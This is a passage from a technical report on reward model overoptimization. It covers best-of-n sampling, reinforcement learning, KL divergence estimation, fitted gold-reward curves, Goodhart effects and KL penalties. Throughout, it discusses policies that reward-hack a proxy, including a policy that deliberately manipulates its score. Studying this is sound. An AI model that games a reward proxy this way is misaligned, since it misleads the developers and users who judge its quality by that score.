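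Reweighting takes almost no extra compute once the pool exists, and λ can take any value, whereas n must be a whole number. Reweighting also depends on the distances between proxy rewards, not just their order as in best-of-n. If a proxy gives one strange answer an enormous score, that answer can take most of the weight even at a modest λ. As with a KL penalty, the same setting applies different pressure to proxies with different scales, but plotting the results against KL divergence removes that problem.

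The pool size limits the KL divergence to log S, or 9.0 nats for 8,192 answers. Once one answer has all the weight, increasing λ cannot raise the divergence further. The estimates become unreliable before then. Computing 1 / Σ wᵢ², the number of answers that effectively contribute, helps detect this. If it drops to two or three per prompt, the gold score is little more reliable than one based on a handful of single samples.

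Aouad and colleagues found the same broad relationship between peak gold reward and the amount of preference data with reweighting as with best-of-n. This agreement is reassuring about the pool methods, but it doesn't show what happens in actual training, which the researchers leave to future work. Both methods can only choose among answers that the reference policy gives. If a flaw in the proxy shows up in only one answer in a trillion, no feasible pool will contain such an answer, but a policy in training can move towards it step by step.

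### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the size and direction of each policy update depend on an answer's advantage, which is how much better or worse the answer did than expected.

In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a value function trained alongside the policy estimates the expected reward. PPO also limits each update, usually by clipping the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the batch was generated (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*). With a clipping range of 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% in one round does not improve the objective. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its R1 model, has no value function. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

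In an overoptimization experiment, the experimenter saves copies of the policy during training, has each copy answer the same held-out prompts, and scores the answers with the proxy and the gold model. Copies saved at equal intervals can miss the peak in the gold score because, as Gao and colleagues found, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps when there is no KL penalty. If the policy has moved 1 nat after 100 steps, it will be near 4 nats after 200 and 9 nats after 300, so saving a copy every 100 steps could skip a peak at 6 nats.

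Reinforcement learning requires a separate run for each proxy and each random seed. Gao and colleagues mostly used PPO's default settings and caution that other settings might produce different trends. Reinforcement learning is still useful to study because developers do train their models this way, and because only training can move a policy tens or hundreds of nats from its starting point.

### Estimating KL divergence in training

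Reinforcement learning has no formula for the KL divergence like the one for best-of-n, so the experimenter has to estimate it from sampled answers. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, so the log-ratio of two policies' probabilities for a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Brown and colleagues note that the KL divergence between two policies' distributions over whole answers likewise equals the expected sum of the divergences between their next-token distributions.

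Comparisons with best-of-n should use the total KL divergence for a whole answer rather than the average per token. If a training log reports an average of 0.05 nats per token and answers are 200 tokens long, the total is about 10 nats. If answers later grow to 400 tokens and the average stays the same, the total doubles to about 20 nats. Many proxies reward length, so it is easy to miss this kind of increase when looking only at the per-token average.

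Training code commonly uses one of three estimators, known as k1, k2 and k3 after a 2020 note by John Schulman. With r for the reference policy's probability of the sampled token divided by the current policy's,

k1 = −log r, k2 = (log r)² / 2, k3 = r − 1 − log r.

Suppose a position has two possible tokens, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The true KL divergence is 0.368 nats.

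| Estimator | Value if the sample is A | Value if the sample is B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.66 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.34 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.67 |

The k1 estimator is right on average but can be negative, although a KL divergence cannot. The k2 estimator is never negative and varies less, but here its average is 23% too low. The k3 estimator is never negative and is right on average.

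In this example k3 is slightly noisier than k1, although many practitioners choose it because they expect it to be less noisy. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) shows that k3 is not guaranteed to have lower variance than k1, and that its variance can even be unbounded. The problem arises when the reference policy often gives an answer that the trained policy almost never gives, because r is enormous when that answer is sampled. Heavily optimized policies are the most likely to have such answers.

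They recommend computing the divergence exactly at each position. The policy and the reference policy have each already produced a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the calculation doesn't have to rely on the one token that was sampled. In the example, this gives 0.368 whichever token is sampled. The estimate for a whole answer still varies with the sampled text, but its variance is never higher than k1's. In tests on GPT-2 fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, this was the most stable estimate they tried.

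Using the same estimator as a penalty creates a different problem. Training follows the penalty's gradient, the direction in which it changes as the policy's parameters change, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient. If a developer adds k1 directly to the training loss, its gradient is the gradient of log π for the sampled token. This averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so the penalty adds noise but does not restrain the policy. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that k2, despite its wrong average, has the right gradient for a single token when placed in the loss. *MDPO* (2025), a study of diffusion language models, uses k2 as its penalty because it is simple and never negative. That may be sensible for training, but the resulting value should not be plotted as the KL divergence.

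In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the consequences by training two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with an exact checker as the reward. Training was stable when k1 was subtracted from the reward, which gives the correct gradient, but unstable at several penalty strengths when k1 was in the loss. With k3, training collapsed when the penalty was in the reward and stayed stable when it was in the loss, even though the gradient is wrong in both places. Configurations with the correct gradient also produced better models. Two runs with "the same KL penalty" may therefore have optimized different objectives. These results are not evidence about overoptimization, because an exact checker leaves little room for a proxy to go wrong.

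The simplest safeguard is to measure divergence separately from training. At each checkpoint, the experimenter can sample fresh answers to held-out prompts and use them to compute the divergence, either exactly at each position or by averaging k1 over enough answers. Reusing answers from an earlier version of the policy will bias the estimate, as will a mismatch in sampling temperature. If the policy generates answers at a temperature below 1, which favours likely tokens, the log-ratios must also use the temperature-adjusted probabilities.

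### Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning

KL divergence, even when estimated perfectly, does not allow a fair comparison between different optimization methods. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n and PPO against the same proxies and found that PPO needed far more KL divergence to achieve the same gain in gold reward, and far more before gold reward began to fall. On a graph of gold reward against KL divergence, best-of-n therefore seems both to improve answers faster and to make them worse faster.

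Much of the difference probably comes from changes that have nothing to do with reward. Suppose that during training a policy comes to begin every answer with a phrase that the reference policy used one time in a hundred. This adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the KL divergence, and may not change the proxy or gold reward. Best-of-n causes little of this drift, because it changes an answer's probability only according to how the proxy ranks it. In small examples, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the highest proxy win rate that any policy could achieve at a given KL divergence. Reinforcement learning can hardly do better than that, and it does worse the more its KL divergence comes from changes that the proxy doesn't reward.

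Gao and colleagues also plotted gold reward against proxy reward, and the two methods look much more alike on that plot. The remaining difference is that reinforcement learning has a larger proxy-gold gap at first, but its gold reward then peaks higher than best-of-n's. So reinforcement learning looks inefficient when judged by KL, but it is the better choice for getting the best answers from a given proxy, at least in that setup.

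The choice of horizontal axis should follow from the claim.

| Horizontal axis | Suitable for | Misleading when |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples, n | Deciding how many answers a deployed system should sample | The comparison includes a trained policy |
| Training steps | Deciding when to stop one particular run | The learning rate, batch size or penalty changes |
| KL divergence per answer | Comparing proxies under one optimization method | It serves to rank different methods |
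| Recalibrated proxy reward | Comparing how much real quality different methods deliver for the same score | The score has a ceiling that many policies reach |

When the proxy is a judge that scores answers from 0 to 9, proxy reward can hit a ceiling. Once most answers score close to 9, proxy reward can hardly rise, and very different policies cluster at the right-hand edge of a graph with proxy reward on the horizontal axis. KL divergence still distinguishes these policies. Experimenters can record the step count, KL divergence, proxy reward and gold reward for each saved copy of the policy using the same set of answers, so recording all four takes little extra work and lets them choose the axis later.

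## Fitting and explaining the curve of gold reward

After measuring gold reward at several levels of optimization pressure, experimenters fit a curve to the results. The curve smooths out some of the measurement noise and estimates where gold reward peaks. It also predicts gold reward at higher pressure, and a further experiment can check that prediction.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to best-of-n and another to reinforcement learning. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence. Close to the reference policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the policy, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. If R is the gain in gold reward over the reference policy, the formulas are

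best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The experimenter fits α and β separately for each proxy and each optimization method. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) In both formulas, α makes the curve rise and β bends it downwards. The peak can be found by setting the slope to zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the curve | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
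| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times that at the peak | e², or about 7.4, times that at the peak |

The best-of-n score peaks at a distance of α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). A caption in the appendix to Gao and colleagues' study mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.

As a hypothetical example, if gold reward is measured in standard deviations and the best-of-n coefficients are α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at d = 2.5, where the KL divergence is 6.25 nats. Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt.

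| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

The top of the curve is very flat. Going from 64 samples to 1,400 raises gold reward by only 0.10, and going from there to 22,000 lowers it by only 0.05. An experimenter can therefore estimate the height of the peak much more accurately than its location.

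The peak's location is even harder to estimate in reinforcement learning, because it depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1, the peak is at 20 nats if β is 0.4 and at 41 nats if β is 0.35. The same proportional error in β would move a best-of-n peak at 6.25 nats only to 8.2 nats.

### How well the formulas predict

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. The formula then predicted gold scores well in new data up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. This was a real test because they chose the formula before seeing the new data, but the extrapolation was fairly short. Using sixty times as many samples increased d by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2.

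The reinforcement learning formula passed a weaker test. The team fitted its coefficients to the early part of each run and compared the resulting curve with the rest of the run, but the team describes only the best-of-n result as a true advance prediction. The team had found both formulas by trying different ones on its own curves. It also reports that results with WebGPT looked similar, but only as a visual impression.

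The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the reference policy, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but the new formula extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power law with a third coefficient, R = d(α − βd^γ), and the best fits had a small γ. When γ is small, d^γ is close to 1 + γ log d, so the power law is nearly the same as the original formula. They kept log d and accepted that the formula probably fails at very small distances.

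Proxy scores were harder to fit than gold scores. They eventually grow roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line fits poorly because the curve bends slightly, especially early on. When the gold reward formulas were refitted to the proxy scores, they consistently underestimated them at higher KL divergence. The proxy-gold gap is therefore likely to be harder to predict than gold reward itself.

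Ordinary linear regression is enough to fit the gold curve, since both formulas are linear in α and β. Plotting R/d gives a visual check on the choice of formula. The points should fall on a straight line when plotted against d for best-of-n, or against log d for reinforcement learning. A bend in the plot means the formula is wrong, and a bend at large d makes an extrapolated peak unreliable. Points at very small d will scatter widely, because dividing by a small number magnifies their errors.

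### Why gold reward rises with the square root of KL divergence

Suppose the gold rewards of the reference policy's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Shifting this distribution up by m produces a KL divergence of m²/(2σ²), so a policy can gain σ√(2KL) in gold reward this way.

Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can gain more. They start from a general inequality: the mean of any quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the mean of e^f under the old one. Let f be t times an answer's gold reward, measured from the reference policy's mean, for any positive number t. Under the reference policy, the mean of e^f is exp(t²σ²/2). The inequality then becomes

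t · gain ≤ KL + t²σ²/2, or gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2KL).

This limit applies to any proxy, including a perfect one, so experimenters can also use it to check a fit. If gold reward is in units of σ, the gain cannot exceed 1.41d, so a best-of-n fit with an α well above 1.41 probably contains a mistake. The reinforcement learning formula with α = 1 and β = 0.4 exceeds the limit below about 0.13 nats, which is another sign that it fails near the origin.

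Real gold rewards are only roughly normal. Aouad and colleagues looked at 8,192 answers to each of four prompts and found that all four reward distributions had a longer tail on the low side. But *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the square-root limit under a weaker assumption, that extreme rewards are no more common than under some normal distribution.

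*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an exact expression for the gain in the reward that the policy optimizes. For the policy π that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, and reference policy π₀,

gain = penalty strength · [KL(π ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π)].

In the three-answer example from the first section, the penalty strength at λ = 20 is 1/20, and the two divergences are 0.47 and 0.77 nats. The formula therefore gives a gain in proxy reward of 0.062, which matches the direct calculation.

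These results explain why gold reward rises quickly at first and then more slowly as KL divergence grows, but not why it later falls, because an upper limit on the gain allows any smaller gain or a loss.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimizing a proxy can break the proxy's relationship with the goal.

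The simplest is regressional, the noisy-proxy case from the first section. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player.

In the extremal kind, optimization pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The proxy may be a simplification that was accurate enough over the range used to fit it, just as a straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Another example is a reward model that keeps rewarding length past the point where extra length helps.

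Causal Goodhart effects occur when someone changes the proxy without changing what normally causes it to track the goal. For example, altering students' grades doesn't teach them anything. Gao and colleagues suggest a similar case for reward models. Informative answers may tend to be long, which makes length a useful sign of quality, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

Adversarial effects involve another agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant give the possibly apocryphal example of a bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. For a reward model, the adversary would be a policy that deliberately manipulates its score. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and they warn that their formulas may not hold for more capable ones. Their policies were GPT-3 models with at most 6 billion parameters, so the warning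 matters more for policies trained today.

### Why ordinary noise cannot explain the fall

The formula for regressional effects in the first section follows from a short calculation. Let X be the gold reward of a random answer from the reference policy, and let the proxy be X̂ = X + Z, where Z is independent noise and both X and Z are normal. The best prediction of X from X̂ is then a straight line, with a slope equal to the covariance of X and X̂ divided by the variance of X̂. Because the noise is independent of the gold reward, the covariance is Var(X). The variance of X̂ is Var(X) + Var(Z). So

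E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X̂]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The slope is positive no matter how noisy the proxy is. Best-of-n chooses an answer using only the proxy, so the expected gold reward of its choice lies on this line. As n grows, the mean proxy reward rises, and the mean gold reward rises with it.

Gao and colleagues also prove an approximate version for noise that isn't normal but stays within narrow bounds, though the result does not extend to every kind of noise. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the tail of the error distribution determines whether excessive optimization is useless or harmful, and that harm is more likely when the tail is long. A fall in gold reward therefore implies either that the noise has unusually frequent large errors or that the proxy's relationship with gold reward changes as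 the proxy score rises.

Gao and colleagues expect that the second explanation, an extremal effect, causes most of the fall in their experiments. This is plausible given the size of the proxies' training set, which had 90,000 comparisons, or 180,000 answers. With n = 60,000, best-of-n typically returns an answer from about the top 1/60,000 of the proxy's ranking, and only about three of the training answers would rank that high for their prompts. With n = 1,000, the corresponding number is about 180. The reference policy can produce such highly ranked answers, but so rarely that the proxy has had almost no chance to learn which of them are bad.

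"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links each coefficient to a kind of Goodhart effect. Proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, so the paper interprets the gap between the proxy's slope and α as the regressional effect, and β as mostly the extremal effect. For example, if the proxy gained 1.3 per unit of d and α were 1, the noise in the proxy would have 30% of the variance of the gold reward. The paper also found that β shrinks smoothly as the reward model gets larger, which fits the idea that larger reward models are more robust.

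The reading of β is reasonable, but α does not measure noise alone. When an experimenter reweights answers by their proxy scores, the initial slope of gold reward against d is √2 times the correlation between proxy and gold reward, with gold reward in standard deviations. Anything that lowers the correlation therefore lowers the slope. In the three-answer example the correlation is 0.88 even though there is no random noise. The whole shortfall from 1 arises because the proxy consistently rewards one feature of the bad answer. Calling this shortfall regressional would suggest that the errors are random, and an experimenter might then expect the proxy to rank answers correctly on average even at high scores.

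Their reading makes a testable prediction. If β reflects distance from the training data, collecting fresh comparisons partway through and retraining the proxy should reduce the damage. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, would add βd log k to the final gold reward and leave the α term unchanged. They assume that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances d add up. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a run that ends at 20 nats would gain 1.79 with one proxy and about 4.3 with four. The second figure is hard to trust, because the advantage of shorter stages comes from the formula's steepness near zero, where the formula is least reliable. Gao and colleagues also expect the result to hold only up to some maximum number of stages.

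### Other shapes the curve can take

A proxy can be wrong without causing gold reward to fall, as with Wahi's constant error. Best-of-n is also unaffected by any other error that leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. Wahi also points out that a proxy can have large errors on answers close to the reference policy, so gold reward may fall without the policy moving far.

Plotting the average gold reward of answers against u, their position in the proxy's ranking from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), helps predict the shape of the gold reward curve for best-of-n. As n increases, the chosen answer tends to rank closer to the top. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* links the four possible shapes of the curve to the slopes of this plot at u = 0 and u = 1.

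| Course of gold reward as n grows | Slope among the lowest-ranked answers | Slope among the highest-ranked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Upward or flat | Upward or flat |
| Rise, then fall | Upward | Downward |
| Fall, then recovery | Downward | Upward |
| Immediate decline | Downward or flat | Downward or flat |

One of its experiments deliberately produced the second pattern. The researchers generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and set the gold reward equal to the proxy reward, except among the highest-scoring answers, where they made gold reward fall as proxy reward rose. Gold reward rose and then fell as n grew.

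A formula can illustrate the same point without a language model. Suppose the average gold reward at rank u is u − u¹⁰⁰, which rises over the bottom 95% of the ranking and then falls to zero at the top. Since best-of-n multiplies the probability of rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, the expected gold reward is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100). The table compares this case with a second, where the average gold reward at rank u is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰.

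| n | Gold reward u − u¹⁰⁰ | Gold reward u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.419 |
| 4 | 0.762 | 0.553 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.500 |
| 26 | 0.757 | 0.447 |
| 100 | 0.490 | 0.581 |
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.918 |

In the first case, gold reward peaks at n = 10 and falls back to its starting value by n = 100, even though the proxy is misleading only in the top 5% of its ranking.

The second case is a counterexample to the four conditions. Its slope is upward at both ends of the ranking, so the conditions predict steady improvement, yet gold reward falls between n = 4 and n = 26 before rising again. That makes two turning points, whereas "Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models" claims to prove that any bounded gold reward has at most one as n grows. The proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The claim does hold when average gold reward has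 at most one turning point along the proxy's ranking. This is plausible for many proxies, but worth checking by plotting gold reward against proxy rank.

The condition at the bottom of the ranking can also be misleading, because it describes what happens as n rises from zero. Experiments start at n = 1, where the answer is equally likely to come from anywhere in the ranking. If gold reward rises with rank only among the very lowest-ranked answers and falls everywhere else, best-of-n will reduce it from the start. The slope at the top is more informative because it determines what happens to gold reward when n is large enough.

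### When no peak appears

If an experiment finds no peak, then gold reward did not fall by more than the measurement error, up to the highest pressure tested, with that proxy and optimization method. Reports of this result should state the highest pressure tested and the largest fall consistent with the error bars.

With the invented best-of-n coefficients above, gold reward is still rising at n = 64, where it has reached 92% of its maximum gain. It peaks at n = 1,400, so an experiment that stopped there would show no fall. The experiment would have to continue to n = 22,000 to show a fall of even 0.05 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues define the peak as the highest reading up to n = 8,192, or 8 nats, which is a lower limit on the true peak for any curve still rising at that point.

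The fitted formula can suggest where a peak might lie beyond the tested range. The experimenter can resample the prompts many times, refit α and β each time, and look at the spread of the fitted peak, α/(2β). If many of the fits have a β of zero or less, the data don't show whether the curve ever turns down. If nearly all have a positive β, a peak is likely as long as the formula continues to hold, and the range of fitted peaks suggests how far the next experiment needs to go.

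But that is a large proviso, because an extremal effect can begin abruptly. "Embedded Agency" compares regressional and extremal effects to interpolation and extrapolation respectively, and describes extremal effects as coming with little or no warning. Suppose average gold reward at rank u is u − u¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the proxy goes wrong only in about the top 0.1% of its ranking. At n = 16 the expected gold reward is 0.940, compared with 0.941 for a proxy without the flaw, a difference no realistic experiment could detect. Gold reward then peaks at n = 100 and falls back to its starting value by n = 10,000.

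A best-of-n experiment in which gold reward never peaks is even weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, which changes the policy differently for a given KL divergence and can reach answers that no feasible pool of samples would contain. An experimenter who plans to train against the proxy therefore needs to measure gold reward during a training run that goes at least as far as the planned one.

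## Varying the KL penalty

Many developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward during training to keep a policy from passing its peak in gold reward. Experiments can test whether the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, and whether a penalized policy has higher gold reward than an unpenalized one that has moved just as far. A large enough penalty will almost always keep the policy close, but that doesn't make the answers any better at a given distance.

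### The penalized objective and its exact optimum

With proxy reward r and penalty coefficient β, training maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The best possible policy reweights the reference policy's answers:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z, and substitute it into the objective. For each prompt the objective becomes

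β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is greatest when π equals π*. This optimal policy is the reweighting in the three-answer example, with λ = 1/β.

The optimal policy π* has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same KL divergence, since a policy with a higher proxy reward would also score higher on the objective. Changing β therefore only changes how far the optimum moves along a single curve, whose direction depends on the proxy alone. Two answers with the same proxy reward keep the relative probability they had under the initial policy, however different their quality.

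For normally distributed proxy rewards with standard deviation σ, the KL divergence of the optimum is σ²/(2β²), so halving the coefficient β quadruples the divergence. To get runs that settle near 2, 8 and 32 nats, an experimenter could start with coefficients of σ/2, σ/4 and σ/8.

In one idealized case, a KL penalty is exactly equivalent to early stopping. Suppose an algorithm without a penalty multiplies each answer's probability by exp(ηr) at every step and rescales. After k steps, its policy is the optimum for a penalty coefficient of β = 1/(kη). With η = 0.1, stopping after 200 steps gives the same policy as training to convergence with a penalty coefficient of 0.05. Real training adjusts shared parameters using noisy samples, so it may pass through different policies.

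### Separating distance from quality

Comparing final policies can make a penalty look more useful than it is. With the coefficients from the earlier invented example (α = 1 and the other 0.4), the reinforcement learning formula gives a gold gain of 1.40 for an unpenalized run that ends at 60 nats and 1.74 for a penalized run that settles at 12 nats. If both runs follow the same curve, the unpenalized policy also had a gain of 1.74 when it passed 12 nats, so stopping it there would have given the same 0.34 improvement without a penalty.

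To tell these cases apart, the experimenter trains policies with several KL coefficients, including zero, and several random seeds for each, keeping everything else the same. The experimenter then plots the gold reward of saved policies against both training step and KL divergence.

| Gold reward against training step | Gold reward against KL divergence | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Curves overlap | Curves overlap | The penalty is too weak to matter |
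| Penalized runs change more slowly or level off | Curves overlap | The penalty acts like early stopping |
| Any pattern | Penalized runs are higher | The penalty improves answers at a given distance |
| Any pattern | Penalized runs are lower | The penalty makes answers worse at a given distance |

Penalized runs should be compared with the unpenalized run stopped at its best point. For a fair comparison, the experimenter chooses the stopping point and the penalty coefficient on one set of prompts and compares the resulting policies on another. Penalized runs should also continue until the KL divergence levels off. If it is still rising at the end, the penalty may only have slowed the policy's movement away from the initial policy.

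### What reinforcement learning experiments found

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, gold reward was the same whichever penalty they used. The penalty made gold reward level off earlier in training, an effect they describe as akin to early stopping.

The penalty did raise proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which widened the proxy-gold gap. This increase makes sense, because a penalty discourages changes that add KL divergence without adding proxy reward. It is more surprising that gold reward did not measurably increase as well, so someone tracking only proxy reward would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was helping.

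Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their zero-penalty run was still somewhat restrained, because PPO limits each update, which indirectly slows the policy's movement away from the reference policy. They don't know why this implicit restraint seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty. Changing PPO's clipping range or number of updates per batch would change the restraint, so a replication would need to keep both fixed.

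In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested the penalty with newer models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, the largest of their judges that score answers without reasoning first. They used no penalty in one run and penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 in the others. When scored by the gold judge, all the policies showed similar reward hacking. One sentence in their paper links high reward from the training judge to weights above 0.01, but a stronger penalty should make high reward harder to reach, so "above" may be a slip for "below".

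They consider their result consistent with the earlier one, but they compare policies by penalty weight, whereas Gao and colleagues compared them at equal KL divergence. A strong enough penalty should stop a policy before its peak, and the weights here may have been too small to do so. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers, so σ is roughly 1. The formula σ²/(2β²) then puts the optimum at a KL divergence of 50 nats for a weight of 0.1 and 5,000 nats for 0.01. These estimates are rough, because scores with a ceiling of 9 cannot stay normally distributed that far out, but they suggest that even the strongest penalty let the policy move far from its starting point.

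GRPO's rescaling also weakens the penalty as answers become more alike, so the same weight restrains a policy less once it has settled on one way of getting high scores. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.15 points per nat when the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and 0.03 points per nat when the standard deviation falls to 0.3.

Some researchers now leave out the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues left it out of their main runs because it hadn't improved performance. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that keeping a policy near its reference can suppress useful changes as well as harmful ones. Their method changes the reward instead and uses KL divergence only to track how far the policy has drifted.

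### Direct preference methods

Some methods have no separate reward model, but they still have a coefficient β. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied three of them. All three start from the exact optimum above, which expresses the reward as β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from another's. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on preference comparisons, using the margin

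m = β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)].

Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes −log σ(m), where m is the margin and σ is the logistic function. IPO minimizes (m − 1)², which pulls the margin towards 1, and SLiC minimizes max(0, 1 − m), which stops pushing the margin up once it reaches 1.

The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each method. The gold reward was the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference. Runs with a small β, which lets the policy move further, often performed best after only a quarter of the training data.

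The smallest model moved furthest and began to decline almost immediately. The largest declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Correcting for length during training changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

Rafailov and colleagues also fitted the reinforcement learning formula from the previous section to the win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, has the same form as the best-of-n formula, and it fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls with distance, but they don't settle which of the two formulas is right.

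A decline can occur even when no policy is optimized against a reward model. One reason is that the loss depends only on the two answers in each comparison. Training can lower the probability of both, as long as the rejected one falls further, and the lost probability then goes to answers the comparisons never covered. In the experiments, win rates at first improved while the preferred answers became less likely, but later fell as the probability of those answers kept dropping.

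These results are two years old and come from small models judged by GPT-4. They fit this report's definition of overoptimization only by analogy, because there is no separate proxy reward to watch rise. They are relevant here mainly because building β into the loss did not prevent a decline.

### When a small KL divergence offers no protection

In the results so far, KL divergence has been a reasonable guide to the risk of overoptimization, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it isn't always. The proof concerns proxies whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) as x grows. With such a proxy, a policy can have a very high average proxy reward and a KL divergence close to zero, with no gain in true quality.

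Suppose the reference policy's chance of scoring above some large threshold t is 1/t³. A new policy raises that chance to 10/t without changing the relative probabilities of outputs on either side of the threshold. Its average proxy reward rises by at least 10 points, whatever the threshold.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, reference policy | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence if scores were normal (nats) |
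|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | about 500 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | about 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | about 50,000 |

With a heavy tail, the same gain takes less KL divergence at higher thresholds, because the policy needs the extreme answers less often and they are not much rarer. With normally distributed scores (standard deviation 1), the same gain takes far more KL divergence at higher thresholds. In the bottom row, 99.9% of the new policy's answers come from the same distribution as before, so if true quality runs from 0 to 1, its average can change by no more than about 0.001.

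In theory, a stronger penalty doesn't help when the reward is heavy-tailed. Z(x) in the exact optimum is then infinite for every β, so some policy can always score higher on the penalized objective. A language model with a length limit has a finite set of answers, so its scores can't have a true heavy tail, but they can behave as if they did over the range that matters.

The theorem proves only that such policies exist. Training may never find an answer that the reference policy gives once in a trillion attempts, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing. They worry more about developers who adjust the penalty to hold KL divergence near a target. A policy trained this way could raise its proxy reward by making rare bad answers more extreme while its other answers got worse.

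They also examined two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

Random sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, so the study also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The highest-scoring sequence was only about 2.6 points above Llama's average, and its probability under Llama was around e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain 0.026 points. Such a small gain for that much divergence is reassuring about these two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and another reward model could behave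 differently.

### Light-tailed errors can still cause a decline

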